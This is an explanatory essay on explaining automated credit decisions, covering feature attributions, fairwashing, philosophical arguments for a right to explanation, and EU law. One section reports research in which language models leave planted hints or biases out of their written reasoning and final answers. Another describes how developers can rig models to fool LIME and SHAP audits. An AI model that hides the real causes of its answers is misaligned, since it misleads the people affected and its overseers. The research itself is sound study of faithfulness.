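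| Points for earning 5,000 euros | Average points | Ana's attribution for income | Effect of earning 100 euros more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 35 | −5 | +1 |
| 40 | 30 | 0 | +1 |
| 20 | 20 | +10 | +1 |

Ana would benefit equally from a rise in income in all three cases, but the attribution for income is negative, zero or positive depending on how the lender treats people who earn much more than she does. Someone who read the zero as "income doesn't matter" would give her bad advice.

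The main theorem generalises this. Suppose a loan officer sees only the attribution and must decide whether a higher income would raise or lower Ana's score. The officer has one worst-case chance of being right when it would raise the score, and another when it would lower it. For any complete and linear method, and any rule for reading the attribution, these two chances add up to at most 1, which tossing a coin also achieves. The proof shows that for any behaviour near Ana and any attribution, some model has both.

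Two assumptions are necessary: that some of the comparison data lie outside the range of changes in question, and that the model is flexible enough to behave one way near Ana and almost any other way elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy the second, but the lender's actual formula does not, because its rate of 10 points per thousand euros is the same everywhere.

The theorem covers worst cases, and networks trained on real data might behave better. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets and used attributions to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input. SHAP and a related method, Integrated Gradients, did little better than guessing. Simpler local methods, including LIME, sometimes did better on tabular data, but no method clearly beat chance on images. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023)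 proves a different impossibility result for very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, and proposes giving attributions to groups of inputs instead of single ones.

These results don't make attributions false. SHAP correctly shows how Ana's case differs from the average, but people use it to answer a different question. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the question first and then, where possible, running the model many times to answer it. A loan officer who wants to know whether 3,700 euros a month would be enough can enter that figure and see the model's output.

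### Written reasoning that leaves out the cause

Researchers usually test a language model's written reasoning by asking a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. In Anthropic's 2025 experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

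In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, including several from late 2025 and early 2026. The models mentioned the hint in 70% of the 10,276 cases where it changed their answer, but the rate ranged from 40% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size made little difference to the rate, while the kind of hint mattered more. The models mentioned a leaked answer key 79% of the time, but mentioned a claim that they had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation only 36% of the time.

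Young found a rate of 75% for DeepSeek-R1, almost double Anthropic's figure, but this does not show that reasoning became much more honest in a year. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and his standard for a mention was broader. The standard can change the rate considerably. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) scored the same 10,276 cases in three ways and got rates of 70%, 74% and 83%. Comparisons between models in one study are therefore more informative than any single percentage.

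Young also found that models mentioned the hint far more often in the reasoning they wrote before answering than in the final answer, which is what a user normally reads. By a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in the reasoning in about 88% of cases and in the final answer in about 29%. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. If a lender used such a model and sent Ana only the final answer, she could miss a factor that the lender could see in its own records.

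Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that leaving out a hint does not make reasoning unfaithful. Any short text has to omit most of what happens inside a network, so the reasoning may be accurate but incomplete. They took cases that fail the hint test and replaced the reasoning with three dots. In many settings this changed more than a fifth of the answers, so the reasoning had influenced those answers. They also had models answer repeatedly, and one small model had a roughly 90% chance of mentioning the professor at least once in 16 attempts. But two other models stayed below 50%, and extra attempts barely helped when the hint was in the question's metadata or in a visual pattern.

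The hint test measures only one aspect of faithfulness. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use four criteria: the written steps must matter to the answer, the answer must depend on them, they must include every critical cause, and they should be logically sound. Reasoning that omits a hint can still meet some of these. But a person affected by a decision receives only one explanation, and if it omits the deciding factor, it is a bad explanation whether researchers call it unfaithful or incomplete.

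Omissions also occur without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found them in ordinary questions, though less often in models trained to reason at length. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) examined a case close to Ana's by having seven language models decide on synthetic loan applications. The researchers made two versions of each application that differed in one respect, and looked for factors that changed decisions without being cited as a reason. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when the application said they belonged to a minority religion. Where this reversed the decision, the model cited religion only 12% of the time. In one pair, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as insurmountable in one version and as outweighed by other strengths in the other.

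Despite such findings, many researchers rely on written reasoning. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on the technique, and found that 22% had central claims that would fail if the reasoning were unfaithful. The same was true of 14 of the 35 medical papers.

Reading a model's internals does not yet solve this. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, judge an explanation by whether it helps someone predict what the model will do when the prompt changes. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared once in 30, so the original names had caused it. They gave an AI agent three tools for reading a model's internal activity and asked it to predict the results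 of many such edits. The agent predicted no better with any of the tools than it did from the transcript alone. The tools' outputs usually included the relevant concepts but almost never identified which one caused the behaviour. The agent could only read the internals, not alter them, so this result is not evidence against experiments that do alter them, like the one that replaced Texas with California.

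### Explanations that mislead on purpose

Fairwashing means using a selected or manipulated explanation to present a discriminatory model as fair. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* recounts that Aïvodji and colleagues formalised it in 2019 as building a stand-in model that looks fair to an auditor who relies on explanations. This is possible because models can reach nearly the same decisions in different ways. In one of Bordt and colleagues' experiments, two models agreed on 94% of cases, but their SHAP explanations could differ even for people who got the same prediction from both.

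In 2020 Slack and colleagues showed that a developer can also deceive LIME and SHAP directly. Both methods run artificial cases through the model, and many of these cases could not exist. The variations of Ana's file, for example, include applicants who have missed 0.4 payments. A developer can build a model that discriminates against real applicants but treats the impossible ones fairly. The explanation will then look harmless because it is computed mostly from the impossible applicants.

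This takes deliberate engineering, which a reviewer could in principle discover by reading the code. A selective explanation is much harder to fault because everything in it is true. Suppose the lender suspects that the points it gives for years at an address put recent immigrants at a disadvantage, and would rather not discuss them. It can tell Ana "one missed payment" and never mention her address. Ana would indeed have got the loan without the missed payment. But she would also have got it if she had lived at her address longer, and the letter gives her no reason to ask about that.

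The lender could even publish a full SHAP explanation and still hide the effect of years at address by comparing Ana with other tenants instead of all applicants. If tenants have lived at their addresses for four years on average, as Ana has, the attribution for years at address is 2 × (4 − 4) = 0. The calculation is correct, and comparing a tenant with other tenants sounds reasonable.

### Do explanations fail when interests conflict?

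Bordt and colleagues argue that these problems make post-hoc explanations of individual decisions unsuitable when the organisation giving the explanation and the person receiving it have opposed interests. They accept that the methods are useful in cooperative settings, such as when engineers look for faults in their own model. But Ana and the lender have opposed interests, because she may use the explanation to contest the loan refusal and the lender would prefer that she couldn't.

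Bordt and colleagues argue that a complex model's decision has no single correct explanation, so someone has to choose the model, the explanation method, its settings and the comparison data. Each choice affects the explanation, and an outsider can rarely prove that a choice was wrong. An organisation can therefore pick whichever defensible explanation is hardest to contest. On a standard dataset of German credit applicants, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. When they switched from one type of model to another, fewer than half of a typical applicant's counterfactuals still worked.

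The claim that there is no correct explanation is most convincing for attributions, which depend on a comparison that somebody has to choose. A counterfactual is true or false of the model, but a lender with 100 true counterfactuals can still choose the least awkward one, so a weaker form of the claim holds for counterfactuals too. Bordt and colleagues show that organisations could exploit this freedom to choose, but do not measure how often this happens. The conflict of interest may also be partial, since a lender profits when a refused applicant learns how to qualify and comes back.

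Bordt and colleagues expect that much of their criticism would not apply to interpretable models, though they know of no research that tests this. Ana's case suggests that the model has to be public as well as simple. The lender uses a formula that is about as interpretable as a model can be, yet its letter still misleads her. If she had the formula, she could work out for herself how much her address counted against her.

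Bordt and colleagues consider how well auditors appointed by a regulator could check explanations, given two levels of access. An auditor who can submit cases and see both decisions and explanations can check whether the two are consistent and test for some kinds of manipulation. An auditor who also has the code and training data can check that the organisation implemented its explanation method properly, and can retrain the model with other settings. But even with full access, an auditor can't tell which of several defensible explanations is correct, and examining a large system this way may take more staff and money than the auditor has.

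They add that an auditor who can query the model no longer needs the organisation's explanations. She can submit her own applications and examine the decisions to find out whether the lender discriminates. This seems right for judging the system as a whole, but the tests do not tell Ana why the lender refused her. She will still receive a letter that the lender wrote, so somebody has to check whether letters like hers are honest.

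An auditor could do this with the same access. She would take a sample of refused applications, add several years to each applicant's time at their address, and count how many refusals become acceptances. She would also count how many of the original letters mentioned the address. If the change reversed a large share of the refusals and hardly any letters mentioned it, the lender would be hiding an important factor, even if every letter were true. Arcuschin and colleagues' experiment has the same design, and their software generates the factors to test, so the auditor need not guess what an organisation might be hiding. She would still have to check that the model she queries is the one that decides real applications, for instance by resubmitting past cases and comparing the results with the lender's records.

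## Why people may be owed an explanation

An auditor who checks whether the lender's letters are honest assumes that the lender owes applicants like Ana an explanation. Philosophers have given several arguments for this assumption, and they support different kinds of explanation. Ana might want any of the following:

- an explanation of the rule, meaning the formula and the 30 points that an applicant needs
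- an explanation of the single decision, meaning how her income, missed payment and years at her address produced a score of 23
- a justification of the rule, meaning evidence that the score predicts repayment and reasons why it is fair to use it

An explanation can show why a decision was made without justifying it. *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (Robbins, 2019) gives the example of a chess player who chooses a move because it makes the board look balanced. This reason doesn't justify the move, even if it is the best one available. Similarly, if an algorithm labels a man dangerous because of his race, a judge who learns this should disregard the algorithm, even if the man is dangerous.

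A justification can also leave a decision unexplained. Even if the lender proved that applicants with fewer than 30 points rarely repay, Ana would still not know why she scored 23. As Huang and Grote (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, this sort of justification concerns using a model on everyone, and most people lack the expertise to check it. They suggest that experts should establish whether a model is reliable, and that the public is entitled to assurance that the experts have done so.

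### Knowing the rules well enough to use them

Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, bases the right on what she calls informed self-advocacy. This is a person's ability to influence an institution's rules, to plan around them, and to object when somebody applies them wrongly or unfairly. Her argument can be set out as follows:

1. People have a right to something if it protects an important and widespread interest from a serious threat, does so better than the alternatives, and has a cost that nobody could reasonably reject.
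2. People have an important interest in informed self-advocacy within institutions that hold power over them and that they cannot realistically avoid.
3. Opaque algorithms and complicated bureaucracies threaten this interest.
4. Explanations protect it better than the alternatives, at a tolerable cost.
5. Therefore, people have a right to explanations from these institutions.

An institution can be unavoidable in this sense even if nobody forces people to use it, because it may distribute something too valuable to go without. Credit is a plausible example. To illustrate the threat, Vredenburgh cites a model that Washington, D.C. introduced in 2009 to identify poorly performing teachers. The city used the results to help decide whom to fire, and teachers couldn't find anyone to explain the results to them.

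Vredenburgh argues that people need explanations as well as evidence of wrongdoing, though a sceptic might say that the evidence is enough and easier to provide. The example is Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013. He was qualified, but every employer rejected him after a personality test. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Most people don't have a father who is a lawyer, and would not have known that the score gave them grounds to complain. To recognise those grounds, they would need to know why the employers thought the test was relevant to the job.

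Vredenburgh's argument therefore supports explaining the rule and the main reasons for it. To help people plan, she would also tell them what generally causes people to meet the rule, such as what helps borrowers repay. She distinguishes this information from the counterfactuals that Wachter and colleagues proposed, which describe only how a model's output depends on its inputs.

Vredenburgh's argument is hardest to defend on cost. A general explanation may be useless to Ana, while tailoring one to each applicant may cost the lender too much. Vredenburgh proposes general descriptions of the rules, together with free experts who help people use them, as caseworkers do in welfare systems. In her Australian example, general information was enough. The government used an algorithm to find people who had been overpaid benefits. The algorithm treated yearly income as if it had been earned evenly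 across the year, so many people with seasonal work got false debt notices. Once campaigners publicised the method, recipients could correct mistakes without a detailed explanation of their own notices.

That method was simple enough to describe in a sentence. A general description of a neural network may have to come from a simpler model that imitates it, with the errors Rudin warned about. Vredenburgh accepts that some descriptions will be somewhat inaccurate, more readily when an institution distributes benefits. When it distributes serious harms or things people are entitled to, she would forbid opaque procedures that keep people from learning how to comply.

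Other critics doubt that explanations would help even if they were accurate. Huang and Grote cite Grote and Paulo, who argue that ordinary people lack the statistical and specialist knowledge to interpret algorithmic explanations correctly. Giving people free access to experts would address much of this objection, but it would cost considerably more than sending a letter that lists the factors in a decision.

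### What those who govern owe the public

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, starts from the power of the decision-maker instead of the needs of the person affected. His argument has this structure:

1. Power over other people conflicts, on the face of it, with their freedom, their equality and their collective control over their shared lives.
2. Those who use power to govern, when the stakes are high, must therefore have the right to use it and must follow proper procedures.
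3. They meet these conditions only if the people they govern can find out whether they do.
4. People can find this out only if those in power can explain how they make decisions.
5. Therefore, those who govern must be able to explain their decisions to the people they govern.

The third premise is the most disputable. To support it, Lazar imagines a town that uses a computer to appoint 100 litter constables at random, in secret and without keeping a record. The next day a constable orders a resident to pick up some litter, but cannot prove that the town appointed her. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give her authority, because authority depends partly on other people being able to know about it. Somebody could reply that she has authority but can't prove it. The example would then show only that secret authority is of little use, which is a weaker reason to explain.

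On this view, the duty is owed mainly to the political community, and only partly to the person affected. If an illegitimate procedure happens to give the right result, everyone else has a complaint even if the person affected has none. Those in power must be able to explain any decision when the public or its representatives ask, but they need not explain each one as they make it. Lazar argues that companies which say people would game a published algorithm can therefore explain it confidentially to elected representatives, as an army should explain its use of AI.

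Lazar's argument mostly supports explaining and justifying the system as a whole. The public needs to know which rules a system applies, whether its data are appropriate evidence, whether it treats similar cases alike, and whether a trivial change to the inputs would reverse a decision. It also needs a record of who made the important choices and on whose authority. None of this requires a detailed technical account of how a neural network works.

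The argument applies less clearly to Ana's lender. Lazar defines governing as settling, implementing and enforcing the norms that determine how an institution functions. Government agencies do this, and so do social media companies when they decide what people may post. A small lender with many competitors hardly governs anyone, but a company whose credit score most lenders used would come much closer to governing. Such a company could not escape the duty by pointing to its terms and conditions, since Lazar thinks consent counts for little when people have no reasonable alternative.

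Lazar also considers a view he attributes to Alex London, that tested accuracy matters more than explanation when the stakes are high, as in medicine. He replies that medicine has clinical trials and doctors whose interests match their patients', while governing power often has neither comparable testing nor shared interests.

### Treating people as able to reason

An argument from respect begins with the idea that people act on reasons of their own. Among the philosophers who connect explanation with agency, Huang and Grote cite Jongepier and Keymolen, whose argument is roughly this:

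1. Respecting people as reasoning agents means leaving them able to form judgments and make plans on the basis of their own reasons.
2. People cannot do this in important matters if they don't know why others have made the decisions that affect them.
3. Therefore, people have a right to know the reasons for an important decision about them, when somebody has those reasons or is responsible for providing them.

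Giving people an explanation might be a matter of respect, and a comparison with lying shows why. If a borrower falsely promises to repay, the person who hands over the money thinks she is lending it when she is giving it away, so the lie prevents her from choosing what she does. Leaving out an explanation can have a similar effect. A patient who hears only that she needs surgery cannot properly decide whether to agree, refuse or get a second opinion, and a technical explanation that she can't follow does not help her.

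The comparison with lying fits the patient better than it fits Ana, because the patient still has to decide about the surgery, while the lender has already refused Ana's loan. But Ana still has to decide whether to object, wait or apply elsewhere, and a selective letter could lead her to choose badly even if everything in it were true.

This argument supports explaining the individual decision by giving the reasons for it. "The network's output was below the threshold" is a cause of the refusal, but Ana wants to know why the lender thought it shouldn't lend to her, and why it relied on a formula to decide. Trivial decisions don't create a right to an explanation. Nor does the right depend on whether a person or a machine did most of the deciding. A doctor who phones a patient with a diagnosis and refuses to explain it wrongs her just as a hospital would by sending her an unexplained result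 from a computer. Even when a system is automated, the people who chose to use it owe the explanation.

### What a feature attribution supplies

The three arguments can be compared with what Ana would learn from her SHAP values:

| | The rule | The single decision | Why the rule is justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vredenburgh's argument | Yes, in general terms | In some high-stakes cases | Yes, the main reasons |
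| Lazar's argument | Yes | When the public needs it | Yes, with evidence |
| Argument from respect | As far as the decision depends on it | Yes, as reasons | As far as the decision depends on it |
| Ana's SHAP values | No | In part | No |

Ana's SHAP values explain the difference between her score and the average, but they do not include the pass mark. If the lender also gave her the average for each input, she could work out the weights. Her income is 500 euros below average, which lowered her score by 5 points, so each thousand euros adds 10 points. This works only because the formula is linear. With a neural network, the same calculation would give a number that might not apply to any other applicant, or even to Ana after a small pay rise.

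No attribution could show an applicant why a missed payment should lower her score by 15 points. A lender that sends every applicant an accurate attribution would therefore provide part of what applicants are owed under the argument from respect, but very little of what they are owed under Vredenburgh's or Lazar's argument.

### Does the decision need explaining, or the system?

Robbins objects to explicability as a principle for AI because he thinks the need for an explanation depends on the decision, not on who or what made it. He expects his daughter to explain herself when she hits her brother, but not when she suddenly starts dancing. He thinks requiring AI in general to be explicable is the same mistake as concluding that children in general must be.

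Such a requirement could also prevent useful applications. Robbins describes software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It was right 93% of the time, compared with 73% for human operators, and was about 30 seconds faster. He thinks it should be judged on its accuracy, because a cardiac arrest that it misses would have gone unnoticed without it. He concedes in a note that this is slightly too optimistic, since operators might come to rely on the software and miss cases they would otherwise have caught.

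The objection is strong against principles that cover all AI, but it does little to weaken the arguments above. Vredenburgh and Lazar confine the duties they defend to high-stakes decisions, and both apply them to human institutions too. Robbins himself lists loan refusals among the decisions that require an explanation. But he thinks explanations exist mainly to give people control over the algorithm, so they should go to the loan officer, who can judge whether an applicant's debts are too high for her income. Ana probably can't judge this herself, but she could with help from one of Vredenburgh's free experts.

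Robbins also objects to using explainable machine learning for important decisions. To check an explanation, the loan officer must already know which considerations are acceptable. But a lender that knows these considerations can write them into an ordinary program and does not need machine learning. Robbins concludes that machine learning should not make any decision that requires an explanation.

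This does not follow, because knowing which considerations are acceptable is different from knowing how much each should count. The lender may be sure that income and missed payments are relevant and still need data to learn that one missed payment should count against an applicant as much as having 1,500 euros less in monthly income. People can also recognise an unacceptable reason without having a complete list of acceptable ones. And lenders have options besides opaque machine learning and hand-written rules. An explainable boosting machine, for example, learns its curves from data, and the loan officer can read them.

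### Should AI meet a higher standard than people?

Human decision-makers are often opaque as well. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that people who assess loans or the risk of reoffending rely heavily on hunches, are frequently wrong about their own motives, and make up reasons afterwards. A well-groomed applicant may have a better chance of a loan than a dishevelled one, though no loan officer would give this as the reason.

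Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reconstructs Zerilli and colleagues' argument from two premises: opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and if they are, it is a mistake to worry that they should be more transparent. This makes the conclusion sound stronger than it is. Zerilli and colleagues support a right to explanation and want AI to be more transparent. They object to demands that a system's inner workings be explained, since nobody demands this of people. Someone who explains why she bought a house names a few decisive considerations and does not describe her brain. They think AI decisions should be explained in the same way, from what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance, which explains behaviour by beliefs and desires.

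The second premise is doubtful, because if people and machines are both too opaque, both should improve. Lazar also questions the comparison with people's private thoughts. A loan officer can say what procedure she followed, what evidence she used and who authorised her to decide, even if she misunderstands her own motives. Institutions already expect this of people, so expecting it of AI systems would not hold them to a higher standard.

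Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a double standard, describing two kinds of situation in which algorithms should be more transparent than people. Other work suggests reasons to agree, one of which is scale. Lazar notes that the head of the company behind COMPAS could affect bail decisions in many places by telling engineers to use a different definition of fairness, which no individual could previously have done outside the proper legal process. A fault in a lender's formula also harms more people than one loan officer's prejudice, because it affects everyone who applies.

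Vredenburgh also argues that explanations are cheaper to produce for algorithms than for people, so the requirements for algorithms should be at least as strict. She relies on explanation tools whose accuracy now looks doubtful, but a simpler version of her argument still holds. The lender can run Ana's file through the algorithm again with one detail changed and see whether the decision changes, but it cannot do this reliably with a loan officer, who may remember the file.

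Explanations by beliefs and desires may also tell us less about machines than about people. If a loan officer says she thought Ana would not repay, other people can guess what sort of reasons she had. A complex model might have picked up a pattern that no person would have considered, and saying that it "believed" Ana would not repay would hide this.

These are good reasons for a stricter standard in many cases, but the argument from scale applies to human decisions too. A bank that gave a thousand loan officers the same secret rulebook would owe the public just as much explanation.

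### Is transparency valuable in itself?

Vredenburgh treats explanation as a means for people to plan, object and influence the rules, and thinks it is sometimes better to reduce their need for it. For example, if banks had to use several different scoring models, it would matter less whether Ana understood any one of them. Zerilli and colleagues think transparency can also become a democratic value in its own right.

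Lazar argues for something close to this. He holds that if people cannot tell whether others are treating them as equals, they do not have equal relations with them, so being able to find out is part of equality and not only a way to secure it. He also argues that someone who bases every decision on a horoscope and happens to do well is less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right. He thinks the same is true of a community that relies on processes it cannot understand. Strictly, this makes transparency valuable as part of equality and self-determination, not by itself, so publishing a formula that no competent citizen could understand would contribute nothing to either.

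The difference would matter if the lender found a substitute for explanations. Suppose independent tests showed that its decisions were accurate and fair, it corrected every error before anyone was harmed, and a free adviser told refused applicants how to qualify. If explanation is only a means, the lender could stop explaining its decisions. If explanation is part of treating people as equals or as reasoning agents, someone would still have a complaint if it stopped. On the argument from respect, Ana would have that complaint. On Lazar's argument, the public would have it, provided that the lender governs.

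How accurate an explanation has to be also depends on why it is owed. If it is owed as a means of helping people get loans, a simplified and slightly false explanation may be good enough, as long as it reliably helps them. That explanation would not satisfy the argument from respect, because Ana would be making plans based on reasons the lender did not actually have.

Researchers can test whether explanations are useful by measuring whether people who receive them correct more errors or make better plans. If they don't, the case for explanations as a means to those ends fails. That result would not refute Lazar's argument, but an institution would still fail in its duty if competent citizens could not use its explanations to tell whether it was acting legitimately.

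## What the law requires decision-makers to explain

Laws in Europe and the United States give people like Ana some of what these arguments support. If she writes to the lender to ask why it refused her, several laws could require it to answer, but they differ in what it must explain.

### A request under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. Even then, it must at least let the person have a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision.

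Article 15(1)(h) lets Ana ask whether the lender made a decision of this kind about her. If it did, she can obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and expected consequences of the processing. Articles 13 and 14 require the lender to provide the same information even if she doesn't ask.

None of these articles uses the word "explanation", which appears only in recital 71. The recital is part of the preamble, which helps courts interpret the law but is not binding by itself. Lawyers therefore disagreed for years about whether the GDPR gave people a right to an explanation. It was also unclear how much human involvement would take a decision outside Article 22. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has since settled the first question and partly answered the second.

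### When a score counts as the decision

The lender might reply that Article 22 does not apply, because a loan officer reviewed Ana's score and could have overruled it. The credit agency SCHUFA raised a similar defence in the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. As Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes, this was the Court's first opportunity to interpret Article 22.

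SCHUFA sells German businesses predictions of whether consumers will pay. A lender refused a woman, OQ, a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the inputs and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

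The Court held that Article 22 has three conditions: there must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must affect the person significantly. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the Court read the word broadly enough to include calculating a score. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. For the third condition, the Court relied on the German court's finding that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. Because lenders depended so heavily on the score, the Court treated producing it as a decision about OQ.

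If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain anything. The bank might have had to, but it generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

Ana's case differs slightly because the lender runs the formula itself, but the Court's reasoning seems to apply within a single company too. If loan officers almost never approve anyone who scores below 30, the score is effectively the decision, even if an officer signs the letter. If the officers read the files and overrule a third of the refusals, the lender can reasonably argue that people decide. The Court did not say where the line falls between these two situations, so the lender should record how often its officers depart from the score.

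### What a meaningful explanation contains

The CJEU case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she was not creditworthy enough. Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic involved. The agency challenged the order, relying on trade secrecy, and lost in October 2019. It had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", but the Austrian court found that this did not enable her to understand her score. The agency provided nothing more after the ruling, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided that the agency had already done enough, so CK went to court again.

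The Vienna court appointed an expert, who concluded that CK needed at least:

- the personal data that went into the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value that the agency assigned to her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value

The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the explanation. She had reason to check it, because the information she had received suggested that her credit standing was very good, yet the operator had doubted, based on the actual assessment, that she could pay €10 a month.

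In February 2025 the CJEU held that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how an automated decision was made and of its result. It reasoned mainly that people cannot effectively give their point of view or contest a decision if they do not understand why it went against them. The organisation must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. The person must be able to understand which of their data the organisation used, and the complexity of the system does not excuse the organisation from explaining.

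The Court did not adopt the expert's list as a minimum. It held that an organisation does not meet its duty merely by sending a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, because neither is concise and intelligible. A lender can still disclose a formula. Ana's formula has only three terms, so it would probably make a good explanation with a sentence or two of commentary.

The Court suggested a more practical kind of explanation. The Vienna court could accept an account of how far different personal data would have changed the result, a suggestion repeated in the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), its press release on the judgment. This is close to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues proposed. The lender could write to Ana:

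> We calculated your score from your monthly income, your missed payments and your years at your current address. You scored 23 and needed 30. You would have got the loan with an income of 3,700 euros, with 7.5 years at your address, or with no missed payment.

This letter probably meets the Court's standard. A letter that said "You did not reach the required score" would not, because it names none of Ana's data. The selective letter that mentions only "one missed payment" should fail too, because Ana could not tell from it that the lender also used her income and address. A feature attribution that misdescribes the model would fail because the lender must explain what it actually applied, which in effect makes faithfulness a legal requirement.

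Vredenburgh and Lazar think institutions owe people a justification of their rules, but the judgment does not require the lender to give one. Ana also cannot easily confirm that the letter is accurate. She has a separate right to see her personal data, so she can check that the lender recorded her income correctly, but she cannot see the model.

### How trade secrets are weighed

Under EU law, information is a trade secret if it is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A credit-scoring formula can easily qualify. Austrian law, as a rule, denied people access to information about the processing of their data if disclosure would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR requires the interests to be weighed in each case, so it does not allow a general exclusion like this.

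A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or the court. That body weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the applicant's interest in understanding the decision, and decides how much she may see. The same procedure applies to other people's personal data, such as the list of scores that the expert wanted in CK's case. The company's interests can limit what the applicant sees but should not lead to a refusal to tell her anything.

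This resembles Lazar's proposal that companies should explain sensitive algorithms confidentially to the public's representatives. It is a sensible compromise, but it depends on somebody pursuing the case, and few people would litigate for years over a phone contract. The CJEU ruled more than five years after CK first won in court, and she still had to return to the Vienna court for a decision on what the agency must tell her.

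A short explanation often avoids the conflict because it need not contain the formula, but it can still reveal part of it. Ana or a competitor could work out from the model letter that 700 euros more income was worth at least the seven points Ana lacked. If the lender regards its weights as secret, it may have to ask the authority how precise the letter must be.

### The Uber fine

Authorities can also punish organisations that break these rules. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, published in October 2026, the Dutch data protection authority found that Uber had automatically deactivated drivers' accounts, temporarily when it suspected fraud or when customers' reviews were too low, and permanently when low reviews persisted. Drivers could not earn money through Uber while their accounts were inactive.

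The case began when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, submitted complaints from 171 French drivers to the French authority. The Dutch authority took over because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands. The incidents took place between 2018 and 2022.

The authority found that Uber had violated the ban on fully automated decisions and had not told drivers enough about those decisions. A better explanation would have fixed only the second violation, because explaining an unlawful decision does not make it lawful. Uber has stopped both violations but has appealed against the fine, and no court has yet issued a final ruling.

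### Credit applicants and people affected by high-risk AI

Since 20 November 2026, Ana has had a second route. Article 18(8) of the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive applies whenever a lender's assessment of creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data. The processing need not be the only basis for the decision, so the article applies even if the loan officer really made it. Ana can request a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. She can also give her point of view and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the refusal. Because this is a directive, she has to rely on the national law that implements it.

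Article 86 of the AI Act applies when a deployer makes a decision using a high-risk system listed in Annex III, which includes systems for recruitment, education, public benefits and credit scoring. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then clearly and meaningfully explain the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision.

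| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Credit directive, Article 18(8) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Solely automated, with significant effects | Credit assessments that involve automated processing | Significant decisions based on a system listed in Annex III |
| Who must explain | The organisation responsible for the data processing | The lender | The deployer |
| What it must explain | The procedure and principles actually applied | The assessment, and the logic, risks and effect of the processing | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
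| Right to human review | Yes, under Article 22(3) | Yes | No |

Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so it will probably add little for someone refused a consumer loan. It could matter more to a job applicant who is rejected by a recruiter who considered an AI system's ranking and read the applications. The credit directive does not cover hiring, and the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions may not apply because the recruiter made a real choice. Article 86 would still entitle the applicant to know what part the ranking played.

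The AI Act also covers a narrower range of technology. Under its definition, an AI system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" (reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). If somebody at the software firm had chosen the weights 10, −15 and 2 by hand, the lender's formula might not count as an AI system. The GDPR and the credit directive would still apply, because they cover automated processing of personal data.

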